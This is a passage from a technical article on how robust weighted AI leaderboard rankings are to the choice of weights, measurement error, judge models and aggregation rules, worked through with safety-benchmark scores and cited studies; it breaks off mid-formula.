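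| Publish a table that must not change at all | Full if the order is identical | 0.206 |

Whether an evaluator calls this ranking stable depends on which row they use. Chen and Jagadish found the same with real data. Across 420 rankings from seven datasets, they compared exact stability with stability measured by three distances that give less weight to changes near the bottom. The rank correlations were only 0.25 to 0.28, so a ranking that looked relatively stable on one measure often didn't on another.

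For shortlists, the share of original members that remain is usually more informative than whether the list is identical. Chen and Jagadish ranked 500 universities with equal weights, then made small changes to the weights. The top 100 stayed identical in only 7% of draws, but on average 98 of the original 100 remained. A buyer who needs five models to test can probably accept one substitution, but a regulator whose rules apply to exactly the top five needs the list to stay the same.

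The fourth row uses what Chen and Jagadish call a priority distance, which sets a penalty for each decision that changes. Their example is the All-NBA basketball awards, which go to 15 players in three groups of five. With 30 players ranked on five statistics, the same 15 received awards in 6.2% of draws, including 1.2% in which they all kept their award level as well. Stability is 0.037 when draws that kept the 15 players but changed their levels get half credit and draws that kept both get full credit. The same distance would work for a leaderboard that sorts models into tiers, because it ignores swaps within a tier.

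The stability scores need careful reading because each distance has its own scale. When a new model takes first place in the fifth row, the first differing place is 1, and the ranking still gets a credit of 0.37. The stability of 0.536 is therefore on a scale that starts at 0.37, not at zero. Counting swapped pairs gives very little credit on long lists, where it is almost as strict as exact stability. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, and a ranking with ten of them swapped would have a Kendall's tau of 0.89 but a credit of only 0.00005. The simple fix is to report the average tau itself, which is 0.52 for the six models.

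The 30 universities show that a lenient distance can make an order look more stable than it is. The equal-weights order had an exact stability of 0.000005 but a general stability of 0.993. The distance behind the second figure adds only $4^{-k}$ for a swap between places $k$ and $k+1$, so a ranking that swaps first and second place still scores 0.78, and no ranking scores below 0.32. A reader would hardly guess from 0.993 that the top five universities stayed the same in only 69% of the draws. Chen and Jagadish report that figure for a shortlist of five, and also that 93% of the five remained on average. An evaluator should publish plainer figures like these first.

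A distance can also help show which weights cause the changes. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues (2026) measure how far a ranking with randomly chosen weights departs from the original. They then divide the effect among the weights using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among the players who produced it.

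### Uniform weights and uniform directions

The shares so far assume that every weight vector is equally likely. Asudeh and colleagues, and later Chen and Jagadish, instead measure volume by treating each weight vector as a direction and making every direction equally likely. They do this because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

With two criteria, a direction is an angle between 0° and 90°, with equal weights at 45°. The angle $\theta$ corresponds to the jailbreak weight $w$ for which $\tan\theta = w/(1-w)$. The tie weight of 0.246 between Gemini 3 and GPT-5 becomes an angle of 18.1°, so Gemini 3 leads for 18.1/90 = 20% of directions instead of 25% of weights. The shares of first places change as follows:

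| Model | Uniform weights | Uniform directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.246 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.177 |
| Claude-4.5 | 0.327 | 0.396 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.270 | 0.226 |

Claude-4.5 gains the most because its range includes equal weights, where uniform directions put more draws. With two criteria, draws are twice as dense around equal weights as at either end. The choice between uniform weights and uniform directions also changes which complete order is the most stable. With uniform weights, it is the order for $w$ above 0.730, which has an exact stability of 0.270, compared with 0.206 for the equal-weights order. With uniform directions, the equal-weights order is more stable, at 0.254 compared with 0.226.

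The effect grows quickly with the number of criteria. Chen and Jagadish give the density of uniform directions among weights that sum to 1. For $n$ criteria, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2)^{n/2}}.$$

With nine criteria, this makes draws 19,683 times as dense at equal weights as at a corner, where one criterion has all the weight. Over-refusal gets more than half the weight in about 0.02% of draws, compared with 0.4% when weights are drawn uniformly.

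The two methods look almost the same in code. For each criterion, the evaluator computes $-\ln U$ to draw uniform weights, or takes the absolute value of a standard normal random number to draw uniform directions. In both cases, dividing by the sum gives weights that add up to 1. It is most important that the evaluator names the method, because it is easy to copy one from a paper and compare the results with figures from the other. Neither method is neutral, but uniform weights are easier to explain when a leaderboard presents its weights as shares of a total.

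### Finding weights that favour a model

Stability measures take a ranking and calculate how many choices of weights produce it. An evaluator, or someone checking an evaluator's work, may instead want to find weights that put a chosen model first. The linear program described earlier does this by finding the weights that maximize the model's lead over its closest rival.

If that largest lead is negative, no weights put the model first. Grok 4's largest lead is −3.9 points, at a jailbreak weight of 0.246. The solver also gives a proof that readers can check by hand, similar to the earlier one using an average of GPT-5 and Gemini 3. A mixture of 34% GPT-5 and 66% Gemini 3 beats Grok 4 by 3.9 points on both criteria, so Grok 4 trails the leader by at least 3.9 points whatever the weights.

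Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic (2020), in *How Reliable are University Rankings?*, ran this kind of search for 609 American universities with 11 attributes. They found that 45 universities could rank first under some set of weights if ties counted, and 28 could if the winner had to lead by a small margin. One of those 28 was 536th in their starting ranking. Only about 12 universities had come first in any of their 10,000 random weightings.

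That result is less damning than it sounds, because the program accepts any weights, including ones that hardly anyone would defend. Dasdan and colleagues ran a second program, which finds the winning weights with the smallest gap between the largest and the smallest. At equal weights, the California Institute of Technology came first. Harvard needed weights of 8.6% on seven attributes and 9.9% on the other four, which are as easy to defend as equal weights. Emory University could also come first, but only with 36% on each of two attributes and zero on six others. Dasdan and colleagues think the weights they derived would look reasonable to a human judge, which is true of Harvard's but not of Emory's. The University of Pennsylvania, tenth in the starting ranking, could not come first under any weights.

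For Gemini 3 on all nine aiXamine criteria, the second program gives the same weights as the earlier worst-case calculation for GPT-5. These weights range only from 0.091 to 0.136, so Gemini 3, like Harvard, could come first without odd-looking weights.

A related search starts from a complete order. If a publisher releases a ranking and the criterion scores but not the weights, a solver can look for weights that reproduce the order. The method in *Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (2024) finds the weights that put the listed items as close as possible to their published places, even when no weights fit perfectly. Users can add limits to rule out weights they consider unreasonable. If even the best weights don't reproduce the order exactly, the publisher did not get it from a plain weighted sum of those scores.

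### Does a small region mean that someone picked the weights?

Asudeh and colleagues suggest that a very small region may be a sign of cherry-picking, since few weights could have produced the ranking. But small regions are also normal in long lists. Their example, CSMetrics, ranks computer science departments using two citation measures. Changing the balance between the measures produces 336 different rankings of the top 100 departments, so the average stability is 0.30%. The default ranking has a stability of 0.32%, close to the average.

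Asudeh and colleagues' result for FIFA's football rankings is weaker evidence against the rankings than they suggest. FIFA gave weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a team's results in the current year and the three before it. Asudeh and colleagues looked at weights very close to these and found that FIFA's order of 100 teams was not among the 100 most stable, which they say casts doubt on the rankings' validity. But 100 teams and four criteria allow a huge number of orders even in a narrow range of weights, so most honestly chosen weights would fail the same test. We would also expect someone with no favourite team to choose round numbers that give less weight to older results.

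A large region doesn't show that the evaluator chose the weights fairly, either. Someone who wanted to promote Qwen3.5-27B could set the jailbreak weight at 0.8, and the resulting order would have the highest exact stability of all 15 under uniform weights. Choosing weights because they give a stable ranking has a similar problem. The most stable CSMetrics ranking takes up 2% of the space, but adopting it would raise the weight on past citations from 0.3 to about 0.61 for a reason unrelated to how much they matter. Asudeh and colleagues guard against this by letting the producer set limits on acceptable weights first. Chen and Jagadish go further and say that stability should not decide which ranking is best.

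Anyone who suspects cherry-picking can learn more by checking the claim that benefits the publisher, usually first place, than by checking the full order. Suppose the maker of GPT-5 published the six-model ranking with a jailbreak weight of 0.247. The full order holds only for weights from 0.246 to 0.249, the smallest of the 15 regions, but GPT-5 stays first up to 0.403. The choice would look suspicious because a slightly lower weight would put Gemini 3 first and 0.247 is an unusual value to pick. A record showing that the company fixed the weight before it saw the scores would remove most of that suspicion, which no volume calculation could do.

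## Separating the effect of weights from measurement error and other choices

Two models can swap ranks because the evaluator changed the weights or because the tests never clearly separated the models. Testing with more prompts can show which of two close models scores higher, but not how bad a successful jailbreak is compared with a refused harmless request. A weight test that treats the published scores as exact attributes every swap to the weights, including swaps that measurement error could explain.

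To tell the two causes apart, an evaluator can run three simulations:

1. Fix the weights and vary the scores. From each test, draw as many prompts as it contains, at random and with repeats allowed, then recompute the scores and rank the models.
2. Fix the scores and vary the weights, as in SMAA.
3. Draw new prompts and new weights in every round.

The evaluator then compares how often each pair of models changes order in the three simulations. (The confidence factor is a version of the first simulation, run only at a model's central weight vector.) The evaluator should keep all the models' results together for each drawn prompt, because a hard prompt tends to lower every model's score, and this shared error cancels out of the gap between two models. Rerunning the models on the same prompts is a narrower check, because it shows only how much their scores change between runs.

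### GPT-5 against Claude-4.5

Deniz and colleagues publish results for individual prompts on their website, so others could resample them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that every score has a standard error of one point and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. Claude-4.5's lead over GPT-5 at jailbreak weight $w$ is $8.3w - 5.6(1-w) = 13.9w - 5.6$ points, with a standard error of

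$$\sqrt{2\left(w^2 + (1-w)^2\right)}.$$

At equal weights, the lead is 1.35 points with a standard error of 1.0. If there was no earlier reason to favour either model, the probability that Claude-4.5 is really ahead is 0.91. The probability that it is really the best of the six is lower, about 0.76, because Qwen3.5-27B is only 0.85 points behind it.

A one-point error is plausible for the over-refusal score, which averages four tests with between 350 and 1,319 prompts each. If a model passed all four at the same rate, the sampling error would be about 0.7 points for GPT-5 and 0.8 for Claude-4.5. One point is probably too large for Claude-4.5's jailbreak score, because a pass rate of 98.5% has little room to vary. Testing both models on the same prompts would also reduce the error in the gap between them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall to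 0.71 and the probability for the pair would rise to 0.97.

The tie weight is uncertain too. Claude-4.5's lead changes by 13.9 points as $w$ goes from 0 to 1, so an error of one point in the lead moves the tie weight by about $1/13.9 = 0.07$. This makes the 95% margin around 0.403 about ±0.14. For any pair, the standard error of the tie weight is roughly the standard error of the gap at that weight divided by $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two models' leads on their better criteria. The table applies this formula to the three changes of leader in the six-model example.

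| Change of leader | $a+b$ | Tie weight | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 to GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.246 | ±0.08 |
| GPT-5 to Claude-4.5 | 13.9 | 0.403 | ±0.14 |
| Claude-4.5 to Qwen3.5-27B | 3.7 | 0.730 | ±0.58 |

The last margin covers most of the weight space. With errors of one point, no weight separates Claude-4.5 from Qwen3.5-27B with 95% confidence, so a buyer shouldn't rely much on the figure of 0.730.

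### Comparing the three simulations

The next table shows how often Claude-4.5 ranks above GPT-5 in each simulation, for two plausible sets of weights.

| What varies | $w$ from 0 to 1 | $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only, at $w = 0.5$ | 91% | 91% |
| Weights only | 60% | 99% |
| Both | 60% | 85% |

Over the whole weight space, adding measurement error leaves the share at 60%, because errors raise the tie weight about as often as they lower it. The last two rows of that column therefore don't show how much the error matters. GPT-5 is ahead with 95% confidence for 24% of weights, and Claude-4.5 for 46%. For the other 30%, where $w$ is between 0.24 and 0.54, neither model is ahead with that confidence. Equal weights fall in this range, though roughly doubling the number of prompts would settle the order there if the lead stayed at 1.35 points.

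When $w$ stays between 0.4 and 0.6, measurement error affects the ranking more than the weights do. Changing only the weights reverses the order in about 1% of draws, while changing both the weights and the error reverses it in 15%. In this range, error accounts for 61% of the variance in the gap, compared with only 8% when $w$ can take any value. How much of a ranking's instability comes from the weights therefore depends partly on how much users disagree about them.

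### Errors that resampling misses

Resampling shows how much the scores would vary with other prompts of the same kinds, but new kinds of prompts could change them much more. Deniz and colleagues split each test into categories, such as types of attack, and found that a model's jailbreak scores had an average standard deviation of 17.8 points across categories, with an average gap of 47 points between its best and worst category. If the ten attack types in one of their jailbreak tests were a random sample of all possible types, a standard deviation of 17.8 would give a model's score on that test a standard error of 5.6 points. A buyer worried about new attacks should resample whole categories, not just the prompts within them.

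The choice of judge is another source of error. Deniz and colleagues rescored their tests with a second general-purpose judge model, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. They concluded that their results did not depend on a single judge, which is reasonable for broad patterns but not for models with similar scores. Their published scores have a standard deviation of roughly 17 points, so a correlation of 0.985 still allows the two judges' scores to differ typically by about three points, more than twice Claude-4.5's lead over GPT-5.

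They also ran nearly all prompts only once, at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose its most likely next word. A study of safety judges found that this setting often fails to remove the randomness between runs, though in principle it should.

### Repeat runs and unreadable answers

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested language models that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then judge the agent's behavior safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning and counted how many verdicts flipped.

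Each judge first received exactly the same prompt three times at temperature 0, to measure a baseline for how often its verdicts changed without any rewording. Verdicts from two of these runs disagreed in 6.8% of cases for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewording flipped roughly 7.9% and 8.7% of verdicts, respectively, so the two judges looked about equally unstable. Subtracting the baseline leaves 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 7.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, so rewording had a much larger effect on Gemini.

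To separate the effect of a leaderboard's weights from measurement error, an evaluator can first compute Kendall's tau between rankings from repeated runs at the same weights, then check how much lower tau is when the weights change. If tau is already 0.9 between repeated runs, a tau of 0.9 after reweighting is no evidence that the weights matter.

Weng and colleagues combined three criteria into one score for each judge. The flip rate after subtracting the baseline had a weight of 0.4. The other two criteria, each with a weight of 0.3, were how consistently verdicts moved from unsafe to safe when the policy became more lenient, and the share of all flips that happened on clear-cut cases when only the wording had changed.

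They then ranked four judges under 2,000 weight vectors drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every draw. It doesn't dominate the others, because one of its 123 flips under the more lenient policy went the wrong way and none of the other judges' flips did. But the published figures imply that it loses first place in only 1–2% of draws, when almost all the weight is on that criterion.

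Last place depended on a choice that had nothing to do with weights. Gemini 3 Flash returned unreadable output in 153 of the 735 comparisons between the original and reworded policies. If Weng and colleagues left these out, its flip rate above the baseline was 7.6%. If they counted each one as a flip, it was 26.6%. The published figures give these results for last place:

| Unreadable output | Last at the published weights | Last most often in random draws |
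|---|---|---|
| Left out | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, in about 77% |
| Counted as a flip | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, in about 63% |

An evaluator who chose either treatment of missing or unreadable answers before drawing the weights would have found one judge last in most draws and missed how much that result depended on the treatment. Repeating the whole weight test under each reasonable treatment would reveal this dependence.

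The policy also mattered. Of the four judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest flip rate above the baseline under the main policy, but the highest under a second policy with a different structure. Repeating runs or changing the weights would not have shown this, because both keep the policy the same.

### Dropping and regrouping metrics

Some evaluators test their weights by removing or regrouping criteria. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinTrace* for a benchmark of how well 13 models use financial data tools. Its overall score is the plain average of nine metrics. A program computes three of them, such as whether the model picked the right tools, and a language model judges the other six, such as the quality of the final answer.

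Cao and colleagues dropped each metric in turn, gave the computed and judged groups equal weight, split the metrics into three equally weighted groups, and replaced the average with the median. Kendall's tau with the published ranking never fell below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs among the 13 models changed order. The same three models ranked highest every time.

In the regrouping and median tests, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 swapped eighth and ninth place. Their overall scores are 0.589 and 0.585. With 800 test questions, a gap that small would exceed sampling error only if the per-question difference between the two models had a standard deviation below about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. That seems unlikely when judges give most of the marks on a five-point scale. The scores probably never reliably distinguished these two models, so their swap is weak evidence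 about the effect of the weights.

The tests support the broad ranking, but they cover a limited range of weights. Dropping a metric lowers its weight from 0.111 to zero, so it doesn't test high weights. GPT-5.4 has the best score for factual correctness of the final answer, ahead of the overall leader, Claude Opus 4.6. Based on the published averages, GPT-5.4 takes first place once correctness gets about 48% of the total weight, which is plausible for a bank that mainly wants correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stays in second place when the computed metrics get half the weight, the highest share Cao and colleagues tried, but loses it to GPT-5.4 at 54%.

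Replacing the judge changed the ranking more than any of these tests did. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, two pairs of models swapped places, including second and third, and tau was 0.949. The new judge didn't favour its own model family, since DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from ninth to tenth.

### Changing the rule that combines the scores

All of these weight tests assume that the evaluator adds up weighted scores. A different rule can reverse an order that no plausible weights would reverse. *Libra-Leaderboard*, the ranking that favours balanced models, measures how far a model is from perfect scores on both safety and capability. With the two scores $x$ and $y$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined score is

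$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2 + (1-y)^2}{2}}.$$

Li and colleagues chose the distance score over a plain average because a gain on one score raises the average by the same amount whether or not the other score is poor. The distance score squares the shortfalls, so large ones count for more. The table shows the results of both rules for jailbreak robustness and over-refusal, with the distance score multiplied by 100.

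| Model | Jailbreak shortfall | Over-refusal shortfall | Average | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 89.05 | 89.0 |
| Claude-4.5 | 1.5 | 17.7 | 90.40 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 20.4 | 89.55 | 85.6 |
| Grok 4 | 26.8 | 11.7 | 80.75 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 29.7 | 5.6 | 82.35 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 5.6 | 72.90 | 65.4 |

Suppose the evaluator and the users agree that safety must count at least as much as helpfulness. With a weighted sum, Claude-4.5 then beats GPT-5 at every allowed weight. The distance rule is consistent with that agreement because it treats the two criteria equally, but it ranks GPT-5 first and Grok 4 above Gemini 3. No weighted sum could produce this order, because GPT-5 beats Claude-4.5 only when the safety weight $w$ is below 0.403 and Grok 4 beats Gemini 3 only when $w$ is above 0.678.

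This is because the distance rule does not weight the two scores in a fixed ratio. The relative weight depends on the model's shortfall on each score. GPT-5's shortfalls are similar, so a small gain in jailbreak robustness counts 9.8/12.1, or 0.81 times, as much as an equal gain on over-refusal. For Claude-4.5, it counts only 1.5/17.7, or 0.08 times, as much. The rule therefore gives Claude-4.5 little credit for stopping almost every jailbreak and penalizes its refusals heavily.

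An evaluator can add weights to the distance rule by multiplying the two squared shortfalls by $w$ and $1-w$ instead of one half each. The weight at which GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 tie then moves from 0.403 to 0.640, so the two rules rank this pair differently for 24% of weights. A weight of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in both rules, so an evaluator should publish the rule along with the weights.

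More data wouldn't remove the disagreement either. With the same one-point errors as before, the distance rule puts GPT-5 ahead at equal weights with a probability of about 0.94, whereas the average puts Claude-4.5 ahead with a probability of 0.91. If the true scores were close to the published ones, extra prompts would move both probabilities closer to 1.

The average suits a buyer who thinks each failure does about the same harm, however many there are. The distance rule suits someone who thinks the tenth failure per hundred requests does more harm than the first, or who wants to push developers to fix their weakest area. A model that dominates another ranks higher under both rules, as it does under any rule that always rewards a higher score, so checking for dominance first also shows which pairs the choice of rule can't affect.

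### Removing a few votes

The top places on a leaderboard can be fragile even when it has only one criterion and therefore no weights. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by scores $\theta$, which it estimates from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the probability that model $i$ beats model $k$ is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_k)})$.

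In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because trying every set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores to confirm the change.

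On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues think the better questions and judges probably explain the difference. MT-bench also has only six models, so its top two may be further apart.

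These figures are worst cases. Removing two random votes from Chatbot Arena would almost never change the leader, so 0.003% doesn't measure how likely the ranking is to be wrong. It does show that the top two models were almost tied, and that which one ranked first depended on a couple of unusual votes.

The same check works for benchmark prompts, but it can't replace a standard error. Suppose one model passes 14 more prompts than another on a test of 1,000. Removing 14 prompts that only the leader passed always erases the lead. If the models differed on 100 prompts, with the leader passing 57 and the other model passing 43, the lead is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. If they differed on 20, with the leader passing 17 and the other model passing 3, the lead is 3.1 standard errors and probably real.

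## What reweighting published AI leaderboards has shown

The top model kept its place in nearly every reweighting of *SKILL-USE*, *LivingArena*, the four safety judges, and the online-store benchmark by Raghuvanshi and colleagues, but those tests covered only four to ten models. Leaderboards with more models and more varied criteria have changed much more when reweighted. Deniz and colleagues ran the fullest test on safety scores, reweighting the aiXamine results with profiles for different users and with random weights.

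### Six user profiles

Deniz and colleagues took the 15 models with the highest equal-weight scores and ranked them again under six profiles. One profile is the equal-weights default. The others stress these criteria:

- Healthcare: hallucination, privacy and safety alignment
- Code assistant: code security, adversarial robustness and jailbreak robustness
- Customer chatbot: fairness, over-refusal and out-of-distribution robustness
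- Content moderator: safety alignment, jailbreak robustness and over-refusal
- Research: privacy, fairness and factual accuracy

The table gives the ranks, out of 15, of the six models used as examples so far.

| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderator | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
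| Claude-4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Four models take first place. GPT-5 leads under three profiles, and Claude-4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-4o lead under one each. (The paper's main text says that the top model changes across four of the six profiles, but its full results show a leader other than GPT-5 in only three.)

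GPT-4o moves the furthest, from first place under the research profile to 14th under the code assistant profile. Of the 15 models, it has the best privacy score, 91.1, and the worst jailbreak score, 51.4. Qwen3.5-27B has the best jailbreak score and the worst privacy score, so it rises under the profiles where GPT-4o falls. The average model moves 6.2 places between its best and worst profile.

On average across all combinations of two profiles, 27% of the 105 model pairs change order. This is equivalent to the mean Kendall's tau of 0.455, because tau equals 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs. These averages understate how many model pairs depend on the choice of profile. In the published ranks, 58 of the 105 pairs (55%) change order at least once across the six profiles.

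Agreement between pairs of rankings varies widely around the mean. The healthcare and research profiles, which both stress privacy, produce similar rankings (tau = 0.79), as do the code-assistant and content-moderator profiles, which both stress jailbreak robustness (tau = 0.77). But the code-assistant and research rankings are almost unrelated (tau = −0.01). Among these 15 models, privacy and jailbreak robustness scores have a correlation of −0.69, so a profile that favors one tends to lower the rank of models that are strong on the other.

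The choice of profile matters more for some models than for others. GPT-5 is never more than 2.4 points behind the leader, so a buyer who chose it without settling on a profile would lose little. GPT-4o trails the leader by 9.1 points in the code-assistant ranking.

Deniz and colleagues describe the profile weights only in words, which makes close results hard to judge. Claude-4.5 leads the healthcare ranking by 0.4 points, and weights based on a slightly different view of what hospitals need could put GPT-5 first. A reader could estimate the weights by regression, since each profile has 15 published totals and nine unknown weights, but rounding would make the estimates rough.

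### Ten thousand random weightings

Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 weight vectors from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. Eight models ranked first at least once. One of the usual top four (GPT-5, Gemini 3, Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5) ranked first in 82% of draws. On average, two thirds of the usual top five stayed in the top five. The mean tau between the random-weight rankings and the equal-weights ranking was 0.775.

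The 0.775 from random weights isn't comparable with the 0.455 from the profiles, so the two figures don't show that random weights disturb the ranking less than realistic ones do.

The profile figure covers only the top 15 models, whose equal-weight scores lie within seven points of each other. The random-weights figure covers all 121 evaluated models, including some with totals around 50, and hardly any weights would put those above GPT-5. The 121 models form 7,260 pairs, of which only 105 are between two models in the top 15. If all 105 reversed and nothing else changed, tau would fall by just 0.03.

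Each random ranking is compared with the equal-weights ranking, which is in the middle of the weight space, whereas the profiles are compared with each other. This difference affects the measured agreement. In the published ranks, the five specialised profiles have a mean tau of 0.57 with the equal-weights ranking but only 0.40 with each other.

Finally, Deniz and colleagues wrote the profiles to represent users with different priorities, whereas random draws aren't meant to represent particular users. Without the exact profile weights, it isn't possible to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from this difference and how much from the choice of models.

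Deniz and colleagues interpret the tau of 0.775 as evidence that broad tiers are stable but the order within a tier is not. The claim about order within a tier is well supported. The share of the top five models that stay in the top five is better evidence than tau of whether tiers are stable, because tau mostly reflects pairs that nobody choosing among the best models would compare.

The random draws also barely test the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Gemini 3 overtakes GPT-5 once over-refusal gets a quarter of the total weight, which rarely happens in the draws. The 82% figure therefore mainly describes what happens when people disagree about the other eight criteria.

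### A leaderboard with no safety criteria

Rankings can be unstable even without a conflict between safety and helpfulness. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six capability tests. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at each of several settings of a Dirichlet distribution and counted how often the usual leader lost first place. The middle column shows the standard deviation of each weight around its average of one sixth.

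| Dirichlet parameter | Typical deviation of a weight | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 63% |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.14 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 12% |

When the weights were drawn uniformly, 23 different models reached first place. The usual leader ranked only 441st on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, so it led by doing well on most of the tests rather than by being best at each. The table also shows that an evaluator could accurately report that the leader is replaced in 12% of draws or in 63%, depending on the distribution chosen for the weights.

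This instability is surprising at first, because the six tests overlap heavily. Scores on two of them, the reasoning test BBH and the exam-style test MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96. Sha and Zhao measure overlap with what they call effective dimensionality. They split the variation in scores into independent directions, and if direction $i$ accounts for a share $\lambda_i$ of the variation, then

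$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if six directions share it equally. For this leaderboard it is 1.7. Most of the differences between models therefore come from general ability, and no reweighting can reverse those differences. But because the list has thousands of models, many of them variants of one another, the best few are probably so close in general ability that the small remaining differences determine which model ranks first.

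Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Dropping MMLU-Pro, which adds almost nothing that BBH doesn't already measure, left tau at 0.946 but moved the leader to fourth place. Keeping only four of the six tests gave a tau between 0.764 and 0.943, depending on which four. However, they give no tau for the random weights, so their figures don't allow a direct comparison. Dropping a test is also the same as giving it zero weight, so a search of the whole weight space already covers it, but it can't include a test that the leaderboard never ran, such as one for over-refusal on a capabilities leaderboard.

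Overlapping tests also distort equally weighted scores. BBH and MMLU-Pro measure nearly the same thing and together get a third of the total weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment that added four copies of a single benchmark to a larger collection, for each of eight benchmarks in turn. Under a plain average of standardised scores, models moved by 5.9 places on average, and one moved by 127. Weights that accounted for the known copies reduced the average movement to 0.15 places or less. aiXamine users would face a similar problem if several of its nine criteria rewarded the same caution, but they would have no labels showing which criteria overlap.

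### An order that held in 94% of trials

A much more reassuring figure comes from a test of how safely chatbots talk to children. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, had four models hold five-turn conversations with simulated children in four age groups, from 6 to 17. An AI judge scored the replies on nine dimensions, such as privacy protection and emotional safety, and each age group had its own weights, from 0.05 to 0.25. GPT-5 came first with 0.777, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.762, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.720 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 0.70. (This is the full GPT-5, not the mini version in the aiXamine data.)

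Murali and colleagues then added random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the weights 10,000 times, and the order of the four models stayed the same in 94% of trials. They also describe the noise as ±10%, which is a different test. A change of up to 10% would keep a weight of 0.05 between 0.045 and 0.055. Noise between −0.1 and 0.1 could triple that weight, and would make it negative a quarter of the time unless the program prevented that.

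The published scores suggest that they used the larger noise. The earlier formula for $p^*$ gives the smallest percentage change in all the weights that could reverse each pair of neighbours in the ranking. If each model's dimension scores were the same at every age, the pair easiest to reverse, Gemini and DeepSeek, would need changes of 18%. Noise of ±10% would then have left the order intact in every trial, but the order held in only 94% of them.

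Even with the larger noise, most trials stay close to the original weights. Privacy has an original weight between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on age, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 0.86 on it against GPT-5's 0.82. With weights averaged across the ages, Claude Sonnet 4 takes first place once privacy gets roughly a third of the total. A school might well want to give privacy that much weight, but few of the trials would come near it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the best score for respecting boundaries, would lead if that dimension got about half the weight.

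The models' scores also made a stable ranking likely. GPT-5 scores at least as high as DeepSeek-V3.1 on every dimension and trails Claude Sonnet 4 only on privacy. None of the nine dimensions measures over-refusal. The closest to helpfulness is educational impact, but all four models score between 0.94 and 0.96 on it, so its weight can do little to change the order.

Measurement error is more likely than noise in the weights to change which model ranks first here. Murali and colleagues describe GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 as statistically significant, but the models' 95% intervals, 0.777 ± 0.016 and 0.762 ± 0.018, overlap. If the errors are independent, the lead is only 1.2 standard errors.

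A few sharply different weightings can be more informative than thousands of small changes. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents take part in behavioural experiments, combines three levels of score with weights of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. The order of the models stays the same even when the third level gets all the weight. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), which tests models on diagnosing plant diseases, raised the weight on safety from 0.2 to 0.5. This changed the order more than its other two alternative weightings did, but the rank correlation with the original was still at least 0.92. Both results are stronger evidence of stability than the 94%, because they cover priorities that someone might actually have.

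### Close scores and conflicting criteria

Rankings change easily when models have similar totals. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models by the interactive dashboards they build. Giving every topic equal weight swaps only DeepSeek and Gemini, whose scores overlap. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how well models adjust their expressed certainty when asked. The same four models rank in the top four under every combined score tried, but the order of the first three, whose error intervals overlap heavily, depends on the weights.

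Closeness isn't enough on its own, however. Two models can have nearly equal totals and still keep their order under almost any weights if one is slightly better at most things. What matters is the size of the lead compared with how much it varies from criterion to criterion. Let $d_j$ be one model's lead over another on criterion $j$, $\bar d$ the average of these leads and $\sigma_d$ their standard deviation. When the weights are uniform over the weight space, the lead in combined score averages $\bar d$ and has a standard deviation of

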